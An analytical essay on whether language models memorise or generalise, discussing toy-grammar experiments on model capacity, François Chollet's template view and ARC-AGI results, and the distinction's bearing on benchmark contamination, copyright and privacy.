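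A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Wang and colleagues treat a category of tokens as a continuous region of this space that includes the gaps between its tokens' points. They expect early training to shape the whole region and later training to affect only the areas near the points.

They tested this with an artificial language of 250 tokens in five equal groups, in which a token from group M always precedes one from group N, and a token from P always precedes one from Q. They averaged the points of the M tokens to get a centre M_c, did the same for P, and created artificial tokens along the line between the two centres:

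x(t) = (1 − t)M_c + tP_c, with t between 0 and 1

They then put each artificial token into a sequence and measured how much probability the model gave to N and Q tokens next. In the largest of three small transformers, a smooth change from predicting N to predicting Q had appeared by step 300 but had weakened by step 76,000. With 8,000 training sequences and 64 per step, these steps are about 2 and 600 passes over the data, so the decline occurred under far more repetition than is usual for a large language model. They call the later structure completely destroyed in the main text, but only weaker and more fragmented in the appendix, which covers all three training runs.

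Wang and colleagues equate the gaps with data the model has not yet seen. This is doubtful because a new sentence still consists of familiar tokens, none of which lies in a gap at the model's input. Late in training, the largest model still gave most of the probability to the correct group after real M and P tokens, even though it responded poorly to artificial ones. The loss of structure in the gaps therefore did not remove the model's knowledge of the groups.

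The second experiment measures memorisation more directly. Its language has 60 tokens in six groups of ten. Every sequence contains one token from each of groups A to E, in that order, with a U token at the beginning or the end. Of the 100,000 possible ABCDE combinations, 50,000 were in the training data, each with all 20 choices and positions of the U token. The number of bits needed to encode a sequence depends on what a model knows:

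no knowledge: 6 × log₂ 60 ≈ 35.44 bits

perfect knowledge of the grammar: log₂(2 × 10⁶) ≈ 20.93 bits

Any average saving on the training sequences beyond 14.51 bits, the difference between these figures, must come from memorising which combinations were in the training data. The training set contains a million distinct sequences, so even a model that had memorised the whole list would need an average of log₂(10⁶), or 19.93 bits, per sequence. That is only 1 bit less than a perfect model of the grammar would need. The effect of memorisation on unseen sequences has no such limit, because a model can assign nearly all its probability to the training list and very little to everything else.

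In all three models, the bits needed for training and unseen combinations fell together at first. Later, the two larger models needed fewer bits for training combinations and more for unseen ones. Wang and colleagues also measured how often a training sequence was more probable than an unseen one, where 50% would mean that neither kind tended to be more probable. The table compares this with a rough estimate of each model's storage capacity, based on Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per weight.

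| Model | Approximate number of weights | Estimated capacity in bits | Training sequence more probable, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 8 dimensions | 1,800 | 6,000 | Slightly above 50% |
| 2 layers, 32 dimensions | 29,000 | 100,000 | About 88% |
| 4 layers, 64 dimensions | 205,000 | 740,000 | Nearly 100% |

It takes about 100,000 bits to record which half of the 100,000 combinations were in the training data. The smallest model had far too little capacity for this, the middle one had about enough, and the largest had more than enough, which matches the order of the results.

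Wang and colleagues present their study as evidence against the view, which they attribute to Morris and colleagues, that models begin to generalise only after filling their capacity with memorised items. Results from early in training support their case, but the order of learning may owe much to the study's design. Every sequence follows the same grammar, so each training step reinforces it, while any one combination recurs only occasionally. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to data with patterns that a model can generalise. The final outcomes are consistent with a capacity limit.

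Their definitions also overlap for the licence header. People produce licence notices by copying a fixed text and changing the year and the owner. A model that has stored the template has learned this process, which counts as generalisation under their definitions, and has also stored a specific combination of tokens, which counts as memorisation.

### Two dimensions

Memorisation and generalisation can vary separately if memorisation concerns the source of an output and generalisation concerns its success on new inputs. The post *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* likewise argues that memorisation "is not incompatible with generalization". It discusses models that give the stock answer to a brainteaser with altered logic. This is overfitting, but the post suggests that it could be benign, harming only answers to similar-sounding problems. The altered growth puzzles described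 earlier would be an example of benign overfitting if the same model could handle growth problems in unfamiliar wording.

| | Right on a wide range of new inputs | Right on few new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on near copies in the training data | Licence header, over all owners | Poem recited from its opening |
| Does not depend on near copies | Sum worked out by a general method | Lucky guess |

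This view is consistent with the conclusion of the argument from templates. It also explains why no single scale fits the experiments. Memorising name pairs more thoroughly helped with new questions, while prolonged training on the artificial grammar made unseen combinations less probable. By definition, neither dimension implies the other, but training that increases memorisation can make generalisation better or worse.

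The practical disadvantage is that researchers have to measure both, and measuring dependence on the training data usually requires a second model trained without the relevant texts.

### Stored programs that fall short of generalisation

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, accepts that language models use templates but doesn't regard this as real generalisation. The forum post *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* quotes his example of the equation ax + b = c. A model could store separate answers, such as x = −1 for 3x + 5 = 2, or it could store a "program template" that computes (c − b)/a for any numbers. Chollet calls the template a "higher order version" of memorising answers. He contrasts it with working out a method for the first time from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

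Chollet sees language models as stores of such programs. He argues that they can blend neighbouring programs, which gives "local generalization" to similar tasks, but can't construct a new program for an unfamiliar task on their own. He makes an exception for systems that use a language model inside a search process.

On Chollet's view, a model that solves the committee problem with new numbers has only retrieved a method. To generalise, it must succeed on a much wider range of tasks, for which it has no method. This definition identifies an ability that tests with new numbers do not measure. But it also means that a person who applies the quadratic formula is only remembering, and that a general procedure for addition counts as memorised if the model retrieves it. Chollet's use of "memorisation" therefore includes much of what other researchers call generalisation.

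A reader of the post objected that Chollet gives no evidence for a difference in kind between a child who improvises and one who has studied. The improviser might just be a more capable version of the same system. Chollet has elsewhere described the two approaches as opposite ends of a spectrum, from deep search over a few simple programs to shallow search over a huge memorised store, which would make the difference one of degree.

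François Chollet's judgement of current systems has changed with the benchmark results. In a keynote in August 2024, he argued that language models could not scale to artificial general intelligence (AGI) (summarised in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*). In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that each ARC puzzle would be new even to someone who had memorised the whole internet. By January 2025, he said that a system which passes the first ARC-AGI benchmark shows something that "isn't pure memorized skill" (quoted in Willison, 2025). But in the abstract of a talk later that year, he still maintained that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization" (Chollet, 2025, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*).

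*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on Chollet's benchmark competition, concludes that AI reasoning remains limited by "knowledge coverage", unlike human reasoning. ARC-AGI-3, a new version of the benchmark released in spring 2026, consists of unfamiliar games that a system has to explore without instructions. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said the best models scored below 1% and any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI.

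The improvement came within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the standard test software, which lets it carry notes forward during a game. With software that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, it scored 98.6% at the same effort setting and 99.9% at a lower one. The model turned the unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, called this "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not claim that the model was AGI. Chollet does not seem to have commented publicly on the result by early October 2026.

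The result is real progress by the standard Chollet set in the spring, and it is hard to explain with a store of complete templates, one for each game. The model may still have combined smaller stored programs, as his account allows. The result also doesn't clearly refute his claim about language models on their own, because he makes an exception for models inside a search process, and the score depended heavily on the surrounding software. But the exception makes his claim less relevant to the systems people now use. It also makes the claim difficult to test if any success on a new task can be credited to the surrounding process.

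### Vague, overlapping or useless

The statement that memorisation and generalisation are not really separate can mean that the boundary between them is vague, that the categories overlap, or that the distinction is useless. None of these claims implies the others. For example, the boundary between day and night is vague, but noon is clearly day, and the distinction is useful. Even numbers and prime numbers have exact definitions, but 2 belongs to both categories.

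Memorisation has a vague boundary because its definition does not specify how close a copy must be to count. Generalisation is vague to the extent that people leave the range of inputs unstated. Templates show that the categories also overlap. The licence header is a clear case of both, so a sharper boundary would not remove the overlap. The categories can still be defined separately, since each has its own criterion, but no behavioural test could assign every output to exactly one of them.

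Some disputes about memorisation are only about what the word means. Researchers who study the internals of language models have disagreed about whether a model that recites a Bible verse has memorised it or has learned a feature, meaning an internal pattern that responds to some property of the input. One side argues that the verse occurs in many documents, so it is a real property of the data and the model is right to learn it. The other side uses "memorisation" for any long recitation from a given opening, without implying a fault. In this side's simplest picture, the model has a feature that responds only to one exact sequence of preceding tokens and predicts one particular next token, whereas an ordinary feature responds to something less specific.

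Both sides agree that the verse is part of the data and that a good language model should learn it, but they disagree about whether "memorisation" implies overfitting. The side that uses the word neutrally adds that models also memorise repeated advertising spam, which one could call overfitting even though the spam is a real property of the data. So we can't tell from frequency alone whether memorising a text is desirable. A template with slots doesn't fit neatly into either memorisation or generalisation, because a feature for it would match the fixed tokens exactly and allow many different tokens in the slots.

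The distinction can still be useful. The choice of definition matters because people ask about memorisation for different reasons, and the same output can count as memorised under one definition but not another.

### Which question matters for which purpose

Benchmark contamination occurs when test items get into a model's training data. Its effect is how much lower the score would be without those items and their near copies. Suppose a model scores 80% on a set of counting problems, would have scored 60% if trained without them, and scores 78% on newly written problems of the same types. Contamination has added 20 points, which makes comparison with other models unfair. But the score is still an accurate guide to performance on new problems of these types, because the model learned methods as well as answers from the leaked items.

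Djiré and colleagues recommend benchmarks whose items change regularly or are generated by a program. A model cannot answer new items by recalling old answers, but the same templates can still cover items that differ only in their numbers.

Copying and privacy concerns depend on whether the output reproduces training content, even if the model also succeeds on new inputs. Merullo and colleagues cite research that found substantial verbatim recitation in a surprisingly large share of ordinary chatbot conversations. With a template, the two concerns often apply to different parts. If the text is protected by copyright, the fixed wording matters, and it is still copied when the slot holds a new name. For privacy, the slot contents usually matter more. A model that completes "My phone number is" with a real person's number from its training data may cause harm, but the same sentence with an invented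 number reveals nothing about anyone. Dividing the template into parts is useful here, although it doesn't make memorisation and generalisation mutually exclusive.

Predicting failure on new problems requires knowing a method's coverage and where its output is right. Let c be the share of new problems that trigger one of the model's familiar methods, r the share of those on which the method is right, and b the model's accuracy on all other problems. Then

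expected accuracy = c × r + (1 − c) × b

The following values are invented.

| New problems | c | r | b | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar problems with new numbers | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 87.5% |
| Familiar wording with a condition that defeats the method | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 29% |
| Unfamiliar problems | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 27.5% |

The two low scores are almost equal but have different causes. On the problems with a changed condition, the model applies a method it should have rejected, so it needs to check whether a method fits the problem before using it. On the unfamiliar problems, it usually has no suitable method and would have to construct one, which is the ability that interests Chollet. The formula doesn't include whether the model memorised its methods, because a misapplied method gives the same wrong answer whether or not it was memorised.
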